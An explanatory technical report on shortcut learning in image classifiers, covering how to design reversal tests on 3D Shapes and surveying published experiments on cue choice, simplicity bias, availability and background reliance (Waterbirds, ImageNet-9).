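Low accuracy on conflict images can have causes other than shortcut reliance, and a few extra training runs can rule out most of them. The most important control is a network trained on the same scenes with all four wall hues equally common for each shape. It should do about equally well on aligned and conflict images, because wall hue and shape were uncorrelated in its training set. If it does badly on both, the network or the training procedure is too weak for the task, and a reversal test will reveal little. If it does well on both, the same kind of network can recognise the shapes against any of the four wall hues, so the first network's low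 conflict accuracy must come from the correlation in its training set.

In a further run, the tester keeps one wall hue throughout training and testing to check that the network can learn shape when the wall gives no information. If the network succeeds here but fails when the hues vary at random, the changing walls are making the shapes harder to learn. Turning the images grey, as Arjovsky and colleagues did with their digits, would work less well here because hues differ in brightness. A green wall would become a lighter grey than a purple one, so some of the cue would remain.

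Splitting the data by scene, as in step 1, guards against errors from memorisation. Every image in 3D Shapes is unique, so a random split of the images would also avoid exact repeats. But it could put an image of a cube in front of a green wall in the test set and an otherwise identical image of a cylinder in the training set. A network that had memorised the training image might answer "cylinder" for the cube because most of the pixels match, and the tester would count this as relying on the wall colour.

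Even after a split by scene, some test images will be nearly identical to training images. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) gives the viewing angles as 15 evenly spaced values from −30 to 30, so neighbouring angles are only about 4 degrees apart. A stricter split could reserve a whole block of neighbouring angles for the test set. Comparing the aligned and conflict images would still be fair, because their viewing angles would be equally unfamiliar.

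The tester can also run the test three times, using wall hue, floor hue and object hue in turn as the cue. Object hue belongs to the object, not the background, so a network that relies on it is using the right part of the picture but the wrong property. To check the procedure, the tester can reverse the floor hue for a network trained with only the wall hue correlated with shape, which should make no difference.

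Another option is to correlate all three hues with the shape in a single training set and reverse them one at a time. This shows which hue the network uses most when all of them are available, but it leaves few images. At a match rate of 100%, the shape determines all three hues and only size and angle can vary, so each shape has 120 images.

The tester can also use 3D Shapes to check whether a network relies on the wall mainly when the object is hard to see. In a tenth of the images of every pairing, the object has the same hue as the wall, which makes its outline fainter. The tester can score these images separately from the rest. If conflict accuracy is much lower on them but aligned accuracy is not, the network probably relies more on the wall when the outline is faint.

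### Published experiments

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, ran a reversal test on 3D Shapes. The label was the viewing angle, divided into two classes, and the cue was floor hue. They followed the construction of Colored MNIST, including its random label flips, so the angle gave the right label only 75% of the time. They made three sets of images that differed in how often floor hue matched the label, and tested on each set after training on the other two. The table compares ordinary training with their method.

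| Match rate in the test set | Match rates in the two training sets | Ordinary training | Direct-effect risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% and 10% | 74.3% | 74.5% |
| 80% | 90% and 10% | 75.5% | 75.1% |
| 10% | 90% and 80% | 10.1% | 74.8% |

The three scores for ordinary training come from networks with different training data, so the difference between 74.3% and 10.1% is not a reversal loss. The pattern is the same as for Colored MNIST. The networks relied on the angle in the first two rows, where the floor was a weak predictor of the label over the two training sets combined, and on the floor in the last row, where it predicted the label better than the angle did.

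The best classifier for the same training data would have scored 10%, so the 10.1% is not evidence that networks find hue easier to use than angle. To test for a preference, Li and colleagues would have needed labels without random flips, as in the worked example above.

Thirteen other training methods, most of them designed to handle differences between training and test data, scored between 10.0% and 10.8% on the reversed set. The method of Li and colleagues first trains a network to predict which training set an image came from, given its label. Because the match rates differ between the sets, floor hue helps with this task, and the network learns to represent it. The method then matches each training image with one from the other class that has a similar representation, and so usually a similar floor hue, which leaves floor hue of little use for predicting the label. The resulting classifier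 scored 74.8% on the reversed set, almost the maximum of 75%, which also confirms that a network can learn the angle from these images.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, correlated many pairs of factors in 3D Shapes, including shape and wall hue. They did not use a match rate. They put the two factors on a common scale, with values a and b, and made the probability of each combination proportional to

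exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

where a smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. They usually set σ to 0.1. If both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the first shape then gets the first wall hue about 61% of the time, the second 33% and the third 5%. Replacing b with 1 − b inverts the correlation, which amounts to a fixed swap of the first shape with the last and the second with the third.

This formula has two side effects that would matter in a reversal test. It makes each of the two middle shapes appear in about 29% of the images, compared with 21% for each of the outer ones. It also gives the first and last shapes hues from opposite ends of the scale, which are neighbours on the colour circle, so they are hard to tell apart.

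Roth and colleagues trained networks without labels and tested them on images whose factors were uncorrelated. Their main score, from 0 to 100, measures how close each number in the network's description of an image comes to depending on a single factor. One existing method had a median score of 77.1 after training without correlations, 69.8 when shape and wall hue were correlated in training, and 49.9 when wall hue was correlated with all five other factors. When they added their own training term, which encourages the network to treat every combination of values as possible, the last score rose to 61.5.

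These scores suggest that correlated training data make networks mix the factors in their representations. A classifier might still classify conflict images correctly from a mixed representation, so the scores cannot replace a reversal loss. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, made a version of 3D Shapes with adjustable dependence between the factors. They also studied representations, measuring how much a network's representation of one factor reveals about the others.

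*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 training methods on six datasets, including 3D Shapes. In one part of the study, two properties were correlated in the training set but independent in the test set, so the cue was randomised rather than reversed. In the worked example, randomising the cue would lower the match rate from 95% to 25%. The resulting accuracy loss would be about 78% of the loss from lowering the match rate to 5%.

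Wiles and colleagues found that colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of training images, was essential on 3D Shapes but harmful on microscope images of cells. This fits the idea that networks use hue as a shortcut in 3D Shapes, because jitter makes hue a less reliable cue during training. But the evidence is indirect, because the main comparisons average each method's improvement across several datasets and do not give separate accuracies for aligned and conflict images.

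Reversal tests on 3D Shapes seem to be rare in work from 2025 and 2026. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) uses 4,000 of the images, with equal numbers of red cubes, blue cubes, red spheres and blue spheres. Object hue and shape are uncorrelated in this set, so there is no correlation to reverse, but the set would make a good control for a test of object hue.

Researchers still use the same construction on other images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes training sets of medical images and handwritten digits in which 95% of the images have matching values of two properties. The test sets have the original, balanced and inverted correlations. Newer collections also offer similar control, such as *MAPS* (2026), a synthetic dataset of 3D scenes for probing vision models.

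### What such simple images cannot show

The wall in 3D Shapes is a large area of one colour, so a network can identify its hue from a few pixels. Real backgrounds are less uniform. Grass can be green or yellow, sunlit or shaded, and may have trees in it. A large reversal loss on 3D Shapes therefore shows that a network will use a very easy background cue, but not that it would use grass in the same way.

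The object is also unusually easy to see, because the pictures have no noise or clutter and nothing stands in front of it. A network that ignores the wall here might still rely on the background in photographs where the animal is blurred or half hidden. The size of the loss on 3D Shapes therefore doesn't reliably predict its size on photographs. Comparing networks or match rates within 3D Shapes is safer, although two networks could rank differently on harder images.

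Neither the objects nor the walls have any texture, so the test can't show whether a network would rely more on texture than on shape, for example by recognising a cow from its hide. A network that relies heavily on texture when it is available might appear to rely on shape here because there is no texture to use.

With only four shapes, a network may also be able to tell them apart by a corner, a rounded top or a straight side, without recognising whole objects. If accuracy stays at 100% after the wall hues are reversed, the network does not need the wall, but it may be using a few edges rather than the overall shape. Adding noise or blur can make the task harder, but testing whether a network recognises whole shapes would require a dataset with more shapes, including some that share the same corners and edges.

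## Controlled experiments on which cue a network takes

Li and colleagues ran a reversal test on 3D Shapes in which floor hue predicted the training labels better than viewing angle did, so relying on floor hue was a good way to predict those labels. To test whether networks favour some cues for reasons other than predictiveness, a researcher can make several cues equally predictive and see which one a network uses.

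### Cues that predict the label equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks only on images in which every cue gives the right label. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles. They then tested the networks on every combination of the cues and scored each answer separately for each cue. If a network sees a small green triangle and answers "class 1", the answer counts as correct for size but wrong for colour and shape.

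The score for a cue is the probability that the network predicts the class the cue points to, averaged over all combinations. By Proposition 1 in the paper, a network scores 100% for a cue if and only if it always predicts that cue's class. Such a network scores exactly 1/L for every other cue, where L is the number of classes.

The first part holds because an average of probabilities can reach 100% only if every one of them is 100%. The second part holds because the test set pairs each colour equally often with every size, so a network that always answers by colour also matches the size in one image out of L. With three classes (L = 3), it scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue.

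A score of 33.3% for shape could also come from guessing, but a score close to 100% for colour rules that out.

A similar count limits the scores of networks that mix cues, which the proposition does not cover. With two cues and three classes, the cues agree on a third of the test images, where one answer can be correct for both. On the rest, an answer can be correct for only one, so the two scores add up to at most 133%. If the sum is much lower, many of the network's answers match neither cue.

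Scimeca and colleagues applied this design to DSprites, a collection of 737,280 pictures of simple shapes on a black background. They added four colours, which made 2,949,120 pictures, and merged orientations that look identical, such as a square before and after a quarter turn. The cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values each. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine their information. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting weights.

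Scimeca and colleagues found that all three kinds of network relied almost entirely on colour, with scores near 100% for that cue. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% for the other cues, as the proposition predicts. ResNet20 was slightly less extreme, making some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the matching cues, the networks relied most on scale, and the order of the rest stayed the same.

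Scimeca and colleagues also used UTKFace, a set of 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, which they divided into two classes. All three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. The networks still classified new images correctly when all three cues agreed. The researchers concluded that none of these cues fully accounted for this accuracy, and suggested that the networks were also using a cue nobody had labelled.

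This is plausible for photographs of faces, but the scores alone do not establish it. A network that took a majority vote among age, gender and ethnicity would be right whenever all three agreed, and would score 75% for each. Comparing photographs that have the same values for all three would be a more direct check. If a network classifies these photographs differently, something else in them must be affecting it.

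### Testing the simplicity explanation

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the complexity of the cues. In theory, a cue's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can assign the labels from it. Nobody can compute this length, so they trained versions of ResNet20 of different sizes on each cue separately and used the size of the smallest one with less than 1% error on its training images as a substitute.

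They then argued that networks with simple rules take up more of the space of possible weights. The argument uses an earlier theoretical result, which says that the probability of getting a function f from random weights is at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of the function and a and b are constants, with a greater than zero. This upper limit falls exponentially as complexity rises. If solutions that use colour are far more common than solutions that use orientation, training is more likely to end at one of them.

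To estimate how common the solutions for each cue were, they started with a network that used that cue, moved its weights by a random amount and retrained it on images in which all the cues agreed. The further they could move the weights before the network switched to another cue, the larger the region of solutions for the original cue. The table compares the results for DSprites.

| Cue | Rank by use | Parameters needed | Rank by size of region |
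|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 | 4 |

Ranking the cues by number of parameters gives exactly the order in which the networks used them, but ranking them by region size puts shape ahead of scale, which the networks used more. For the faces, region size does match the order of use, but the steepness of the error does not. The error rises more steeply around solutions that use gender than around those that use age, although the networks used gender more. The evidence for simplicity is therefore better than the evidence for the proposed mechanism.

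The measure of simplicity also partly measures how easy a cue is for ResNet20, because it counts how many parameters that network needs. This is close to what the measure should explain. The other two architectures gave the same order, which helps, but other pairs of cues and predictions made in advance would provide stronger support.

Other pairs of cues show the same pattern. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues combined a handwritten 0 with a car in each image of one class, and a handwritten 1 with a truck in each image of the other. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the vehicle was replaced. Larger networks did not use the vehicle either, nor did networks trained with several methods meant to make training more robust.

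In *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) gave both cues the same number of pixels. Each training picture contained 27 scattered dots, whose distribution depended on the class, and three small symbols totaling 27 pixels, whose combination depended on the class. After training, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units scored 96.17% on pictures with only the dots and 33.26% on pictures with only the symbols, about the 33.3% expected from guessing among three classes.

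When trained only on the symbols, the same kind of network scored 100% on them, but it needed about 849 passes through the training data, compared with 95 for the dots. Wolnitza and Dellen suggest that training settles on the solution it can reach sooner.

They then gave 23% of the training pictures a dot pattern from the wrong class. Accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85.01%, while accuracy on the dots alone fell to 77.38%. The best classifier for these data would use only the symbols, which always matched the label, so the network still relied on the dots more than it should. But it did learn the symbols, the harder cue, once the dots no longer matched every label.

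Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this trade-off into a prediction. They compare training with finding the shortest description of the labels. The description has a fixed part, the bits needed to state a rule, and a part that grows with the number of training images N, the bits needed to correct what the rule gets wrong. A more complex rule becomes worthwhile when

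N × (bits saved per image) > extra bits needed to state the rule

Suppose that recognising digits takes 1,000 more bits to describe than recognising colours, but saves 0.2 bits per image because digits predict the labels better. The shortest description would then use colour for datasets of fewer than 5,000 images and digits for larger ones. If both cues always predict the label correctly, digits save nothing, and the shortest description uses colour however large the dataset is. That fits the results on DSprites, where all the cues were perfectly predictive and networks relied on colour.

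To estimate how complex a rule is, Marty and colleagues trained networks on sets in which only one cue was informative and measured how quickly the networks learned. They then predicted which cue networks would rely on when the cues competed. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour was simpler than the digit but usually predicted the label less reliably. Networks relied on the colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. Making the colour less reliable caused the switch to happen with fewer images.

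Another experiment added a watermark to the edge of each picture. The watermark predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network had to memorise many different patterns to use it. Networks trained on a moderate number of images used the digit, and those trained on more images used the watermark. More data can therefore reduce reliance on an easy shortcut and increase reliance on a complicated one. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed numbers of training images at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts that they drop one cue entirely when they take up another.

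This is better evidence for the simplicity explanation than the ranking on DSprites, because Marty and colleagues measured each cue separately and predicted a result for cues in combination. It doesn't explain why simple rules come first. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, attribute much of the effect to the design of common networks. They tested untrained networks with random weights and found that those with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks with other units, such as sine or tanh, computed more complex functions as their weights grew.

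Teney and colleagues then trained such networks on handwritten digits next to a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted a number. They multiplied the input to each unit by a constant, which made the untrained network's function more complex. With a small constant, the networks learned the colour more easily. They learned the digit best with an intermediate constant, and their accuracy on the digit fell again with larger ones. So a network does not have to favour the simplest cue, but most networks in common use have components that bias them towards it.

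It is less certain that networks learn simple rules because those rules fill more of the space of weights. If that were the whole explanation, choosing at random among all networks that fit the training data should give about the same result as ordinary training. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, using small networks whose weights could take only two values. With 30 to 600 training images, ordinary training was generally more accurate on new images than random choice, but its advantage shrank as the number of training images grew. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that random choice does worse than ordinary training in one simplified kind of network when the network is wide compared with its depth. Both studies concern accuracy on ordinary new images, not shortcuts. They suggest that the volume of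 solutions matters in some settings, but that the training method matters too.

### Separating availability from predictive value

A cue's availability is how easily a network can extract it from an image, and its predictivity is how well it predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied the two independently. Their artificial data have a core cue and a shortcut cue, each a single number. Each number is scattered around a positive average in one class and the matching negative average in the other, so its sign indicates the class. The sign is right more often when the averages are further from zero. It is right 90% of the time when they are 1.28 standard deviations from zero, and 85% of the time at 1.04.

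The researchers multiplied each number by a chosen factor and spread it over 100 inputs to the network. A shortcut with a factor of 64 produces inputs 64 times as large as a core cue with a factor of 1, but contains no more information about the class. The researchers could therefore make the shortcut both more available and less predictive.

To measure reliance, they tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers. If the network agrees with the sign of each cue at least half the time, their formula amounts to

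reliance on the shortcut = 2 × (share of answers that agree with the shortcut − share that agree with the core cue)

This gives 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. They then compare the network with the best classifier for the same data:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

The comparison matters because the best classifier usually makes some use of both cues. Suppose the core cue is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, and the two are correlated as they were in the experiments. The best classifier then agrees with the core cue at about 92% of the test points and with the shortcut at about 58%, which gives a reliance of −0.67. A network that used the cues equally would agree with each at 75% of the points. Its reliance would be zero, but its shortcut bias would be 0.67.

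When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger factor. When the shortcut's factor was large enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive than the core cue. The bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers, and it was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs. Networks also favoured a cue that was easier to recover because it had passed through fewer layers of random transformation.

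They repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the class. The circle was the shortcut, and they made it up to five times as large as the square. A ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, relied more on the circle as it grew, although the larger size did not make the circle's colour more informative. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle's colour predicted the class less reliably than the square's. This suggests one reason networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the object does.

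The paper also gives a theoretical explanation. It asks how much a network's output changes when someone rescales one of the cues. In a linear network, rescaling either cue has the same effect, however large their factors are. In a ReLU network, the output is more sensitive to the cue for which

factor × distance of the class average from zero

is larger. For equally predictive cues, this is always the more available one. For a core cue that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, the shortcut has the greater effect once its factor is about 1.2 times as large, since 1.28 divided by 1.04 is about 1.2.

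These theorems assume a two-layer network whose first layer is so wide that a simpler model, called a kernel method, approximates its training. They replace the formula for ReLU units with a quadratic approximation. They also assume that the examples in each class lie very close to the class average. This fits poorly with a cue that is right only 85% of the time, because examples that close to the average would hardly ever have the wrong sign. The difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity. The theorems therefore predict the direction of the bias but are a weak guide to its size.

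*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* calls the assumption of tightly packed examples "somewhat risky" and works out what happens to linear networks without it. It treats the training data as groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. If the averages of the groups point in unrelated directions, the weight that the trained network gives to a group's direction is

πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its average from zero and v is the average variance within the groups. With m and v both equal to 1, a group with 45% of the images gets a weight of 0.31 and a group with 5% gets 0.05. With v equal to zero, both get a weight of 1. A linear network can therefore favour the shortcut simply because most of the training images contain it, even if greater availability alone would not have this effect. The paper also shows that penalising large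 margins does not remove this preference, so margins cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

Availability is harder to define in real images than in artificial data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* looks at how much of the pixel variation a cue accounts for. In a version of Colored MNIST with a 90% match rate, colour accounts for 25.43% of the variation, and the paper argues that networks learn such high-variance cues first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures how closely a set of labels lines up with the patterns a network learns fastest. In tests on photographs of birds and faces, labels based on the shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. But the researchers had found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the measure described a shortcut they already knew about.

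Hermann and colleagues used images from Waterbirds to test the effect of availability. In their training sets of 1,200 images, the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and they varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where the bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. The best possible classifier's accuracy would have changed far less, because the bird still predicted the label almost perfectly. The same happened with photographs of faces that people had labelled as attractive or not, where smiling was the shortcut.

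They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. To check this, they made the background less available by enlarging the bird, or by removing patches of the background, turning it grey, blurring it or adding noise to it. The networks then classified more of the conflict images by the bird. The patch, colour, blur and noise experiments are cleaner evidence, because enlarging the bird also makes its details easier to see. The background experiments gave similar results with a larger network that was pretrained on ImageNet and had only its last layer retrained.

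The small training sets may also have contributed. Birds of many species and poses are hard to learn from 1,200 pictures, and Marty and colleagues' results suggest that a network might rely less on the background if it were trained on more pictures. The experiment shows a bias with this amount of data but doesn't measure how large it would be with 100 times as much.

### Raising the match rate in steps

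Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They assigned a texture to each class and blended one texture into each photograph. They raised the match rate, the share of photographs blended with their own class's texture, step by step. With ten classes, a match rate of 10% means that texture has no relation to the label. They tested each model both with conflicting cues and with one cue suppressed.

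In their first test on these photographs, they took six networks already trained on other images, froze their weights and trained only a simple classifier, called a probe, on each network's output. They trained a seventh probe directly on the pixels. The table gives the average results, and its following rates count answers that match the texture.

| Match rate in training | Accuracy on matched images | Accuracy on conflict images | Following rate on conflict images | Accuracy with texture suppressed | Following rate with object suppressed |
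|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 66.1% | 23.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 65.7% | 35.8% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

Conflict accuracy fell from 56.9% to 11.4%, with most of the drop between match rates of 75% and 100%. A probe that relied only on texture would have misclassified a quarter of the training images at a 75% match rate, because their textures were misleading, but none at 100%.

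The following rate, the share of conflict images assigned to the texture's class, shows what kind of errors the probes made. At a match rate of 10%, the probes got 43.1% of the conflict images wrong. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would put 4.8% in each, and the texture's class got 4.9%, so the probes were confusing objects with one another and not following the texture. At a match rate of 100%, an even spread would put 9.8% in the texture's class, but it got 85.5%.

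Park and colleagues describe the matched images as having the same correlation as the training images, but all or nearly all of the matched images were probably aligned. At a training match rate of 25%, accuracy on the matched images was 72.0%. A test set with that match rate could give at most 66.4%, even if every aligned image were classified correctly. If so, the difference between matched and conflict accuracy is the aligned-conflict gap, which rises from 1 point at a match rate of 10% to about 46 points at 75% and 89 points at 100%.

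The last two columns come from the suppressed views. In one view, the researchers removed the texture and left the object, and in the other, they blurred the object and mixed it at 10% strength with 90% texture. As the match rate rose from 10% to 75%, accuracy on conflict images fell by 12 points, but accuracy without the texture fell by only 3. The probes had still learned to recognise most of the objects, but a conflicting texture overrode that information. At 100%, accuracy without the texture was only 35.6%, so these probes had also learned less about the objects.

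Shortcuts explain only some of the difference between the two views. Even at a match rate of 10%, removing the texture raised accuracy from 56.9% to 65.9%, presumably because the texture had been hiding part of the object. As the researchers increased the overlay from its faintest to its strongest setting, conflict accuracy fell from 70.4% to 52.0% at this match rate and from 28.2% to 7.8% at a match rate of 100%. A strong texture lowers accuracy partly by covering the object, but at every strength the probes did much worse on conflict images when the texture had always matched the label in training.

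Probes with similar accuracy on matched images could differ greatly on conflict images. On one vision transformer, a probe trained at a 50% match rate scored 89.4% on matched images and 72.5% on conflict images. A probe trained on degraded images whose textures always matched scored 89.1% and 3.7%, respectively. The comparison also shows that degrading images does not prevent a shortcut if the cue remains visible and reliable.

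A frozen probe tests how easily a classifier can find a shortcut in existing features, not what the network would have learned from training on the textured photographs. Park and colleagues therefore also trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet18 end to end. After training at a match rate of 10%, the two networks averaged 30.5% accuracy on conflict images and followed the texture on 6.8% of them. After training at 75%, they averaged 8.8% accuracy and followed the texture on 74.7%.

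All the networks then trained further on images whose texture strongly predicted the label. One epoch, a single pass through the training data, removed most of the benefit of the earlier training. The networks that had started at a match rate of 10% fell from 30.5% to 4.7% on conflict images, and their following rate rose from 6.8% to 82.7%. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture on every conflict image.

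More of the benefit remained in a similar experiment with textured digits. After one epoch of such training, a small convolutional network that had started at a match rate of 25% still classified 63.3% of the conflict images correctly, compared with 12.5% for one that had started at 75%. Digits are much easier to recognise than the objects in CIFAR-10, and these networks may have learned them well enough that the texture added little at first. How quickly a network learns a new shortcut probably depends on how well it already classifies images without it.

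### What the results mean for a reversal test

The same architecture can give very different results, so a reversal loss describes a model trained on particular data, not a type of network. Park and colleagues' networks lost about 26 points of accuracy on conflict images in one epoch, with no change in architecture. Hermann and colleagues changed the bias of a ResNet18 by enlarging a circle. A report of a reversal loss should therefore include the match rates, the size and strength of the cue, the number of training images and any earlier training.

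Differences between architectures also depend on the data. In the digit experiment, one small network used attention, which combines information from different parts of an image. After starting at a match rate of 25%, it scored 95.4% on conflict images, about 32 points more than the convolutional network. When both started at 100%, it scored 48.0% and the convolutional network 3.2%, a difference of about 45 points. A comparison of architectures should therefore use the same training images and cover several match rates.

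A model that does well on the reversal test can also start relying on the background later, if its makers fine-tune it on new images in which the background predicts the label. They need to repeat the test after such fine-tuning, even if they change only the last layer, because Park and colleagues' probes learned shortcuts from networks whose weights stayed fixed.

### What these designs leave open about natural images

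The dominant colour cue in DSprites belongs to the object, so the result does not show that networks favour backgrounds over objects. The result may also depend on the values chosen for each property. White, red, green and blue are easy to tell apart, and three similar shades of green might have been harder to learn than three very different sizes. The experiment therefore ranks only the versions of colour, scale, shape and orientation that it tested.

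The textures in Park and colleagues' experiment are artificial too. Each class has one texture, which covers the whole picture and has no physical connection with the object. A real background often affects the lighting on the object and may hide part of it. Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to controlled changes of this kind. They also note that CIFAR-10 has no object outlines, so they could not perfectly separate object from texture in the suppressed views.

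Natural photographs usually contain many cues that each predict the label some of the time, such as the background, lighting, camera angle and parts of the object. Marty and colleagues point out that their theory treats cues as separate, while a network trained on real images may blend several and have no single dominant cue. The unexplained accuracy on UTKFace may be an example of this blending. The experimenters also choose the match rate, so their results show how a network responds to a correlation of a given strength, but don't show how strong such correlations are in the photographs people use for training.

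## Photographs with chosen backgrounds

Park and colleagues covered photographs with artificial textures. For more realistic surroundings, a tester can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto another, or use an image generator to create the object and background together. Either method still lets the tester set the match rate, which is not possible with photographs used without selection or editing.

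### Birds on land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting birds from one collection of photographs onto scenes from another. The waterbird class contains seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and the landbird class contains all other birds. The water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Hermann and colleagues later used images from this dataset to vary how well the background predicted the label.

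Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups, which differ greatly in size in the training set. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half the birds of each class are on land and half on water. This randomises the background instead of reversing it, but a tester can still calculate the reversal loss by scoring the four groups separately.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy when backgrounds match labels as often as they do in training.

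These two scores also limit the possible accuracies of the other groups. Suppose the worst group was waterbirds on land. They make up 1.2% of the training set, so their errors contribute only about 0.5 points to the overall error of 2.7%. Even if all the other errors were on waterbirds on water, accuracy on that group would still be about 90%, so changing the background from water to land lowered accuracy on waterbirds by at least 30 points. Accuracy on aligned images, for both classes together, must have been 98% or 99%.

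The result depended heavily on how long and in what way the network trained.

| Ordinary training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, test | Worst group, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.7% |
| 300 epochs, standard penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

Average accuracy differs by less than 4 points between the rows, while worst-group accuracy differs by more than 50 points. In the last row, the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified 40% of the worst group in the test set. It must have memorised some of those training images without learning what they had in common. Checking accuracy by group on the training set would not have revealed the shortcut.

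Sagawa and colleagues also trained the network with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. With the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. The group DRO result serves as a control because it shows that the same kind of network can classify most of the difficult images after training on the same pictures.

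Part of the low worst-group accuracy comes from the surplus of landbirds. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of the Waterbirds dataset. The surplus has less effect on the accuracy gap of at least 30 points between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

### Same-class and random-class backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested networks that had learned from unedited photographs. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, such as dogs, insects, vehicles and fish, with 450 test images in each. They called the result ImageNet-9 and made seven edited versions of it. Some contain only the background or only the object, and three place each object on a new background:

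- Mixed-Same uses a background from another image of the same class;
- Mixed-Rand uses a background from a randomly chosen class;
- Mixed-Next uses a background from the next class in a fixed order, which makes it a fixed swap.

The main measure, the background gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet with one trained only on images from the nine classes, and shows why the baseline is accuracy on Mixed-Same rather than on the original photographs.

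| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Original minus Mixed-Rand | 19.9 points | 20.7 points |
| Mixed-Same minus Mixed-Rand | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The background gap is more than twice as large for the second network, although the plain drop is about the same for both. The plain drop probably overstates how much the first network relies on the background. That network lost most of its accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Same, where the background still points to the right class, so the editing itself probably caused much of the loss. The editing affects both mixed versions, so its effect largely cancels out in the background gap.

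The gap measures only the effect of class information in the background. An object's original background may also help a classifier in other ways, for example by indicating the object's size or containing its shadow. Mixed-Same removes that help, so some of the drop in accuracy from the original photographs to Mixed-Same may be a real effect of the background.

The background gap is slightly smaller than the aligned-conflict gap. With nine classes, a random background matches the object's class one time in nine, so going from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand lowers the match rate from 100% to about 11%. Dividing the two networks' background gaps by that change, about 0.89, gives aligned-conflict gaps of about 7 and 16 points.

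Across the architectures that Xiao and colleagues tested, the background gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. They tested whether ImageNet's larger number of images or finer classes explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

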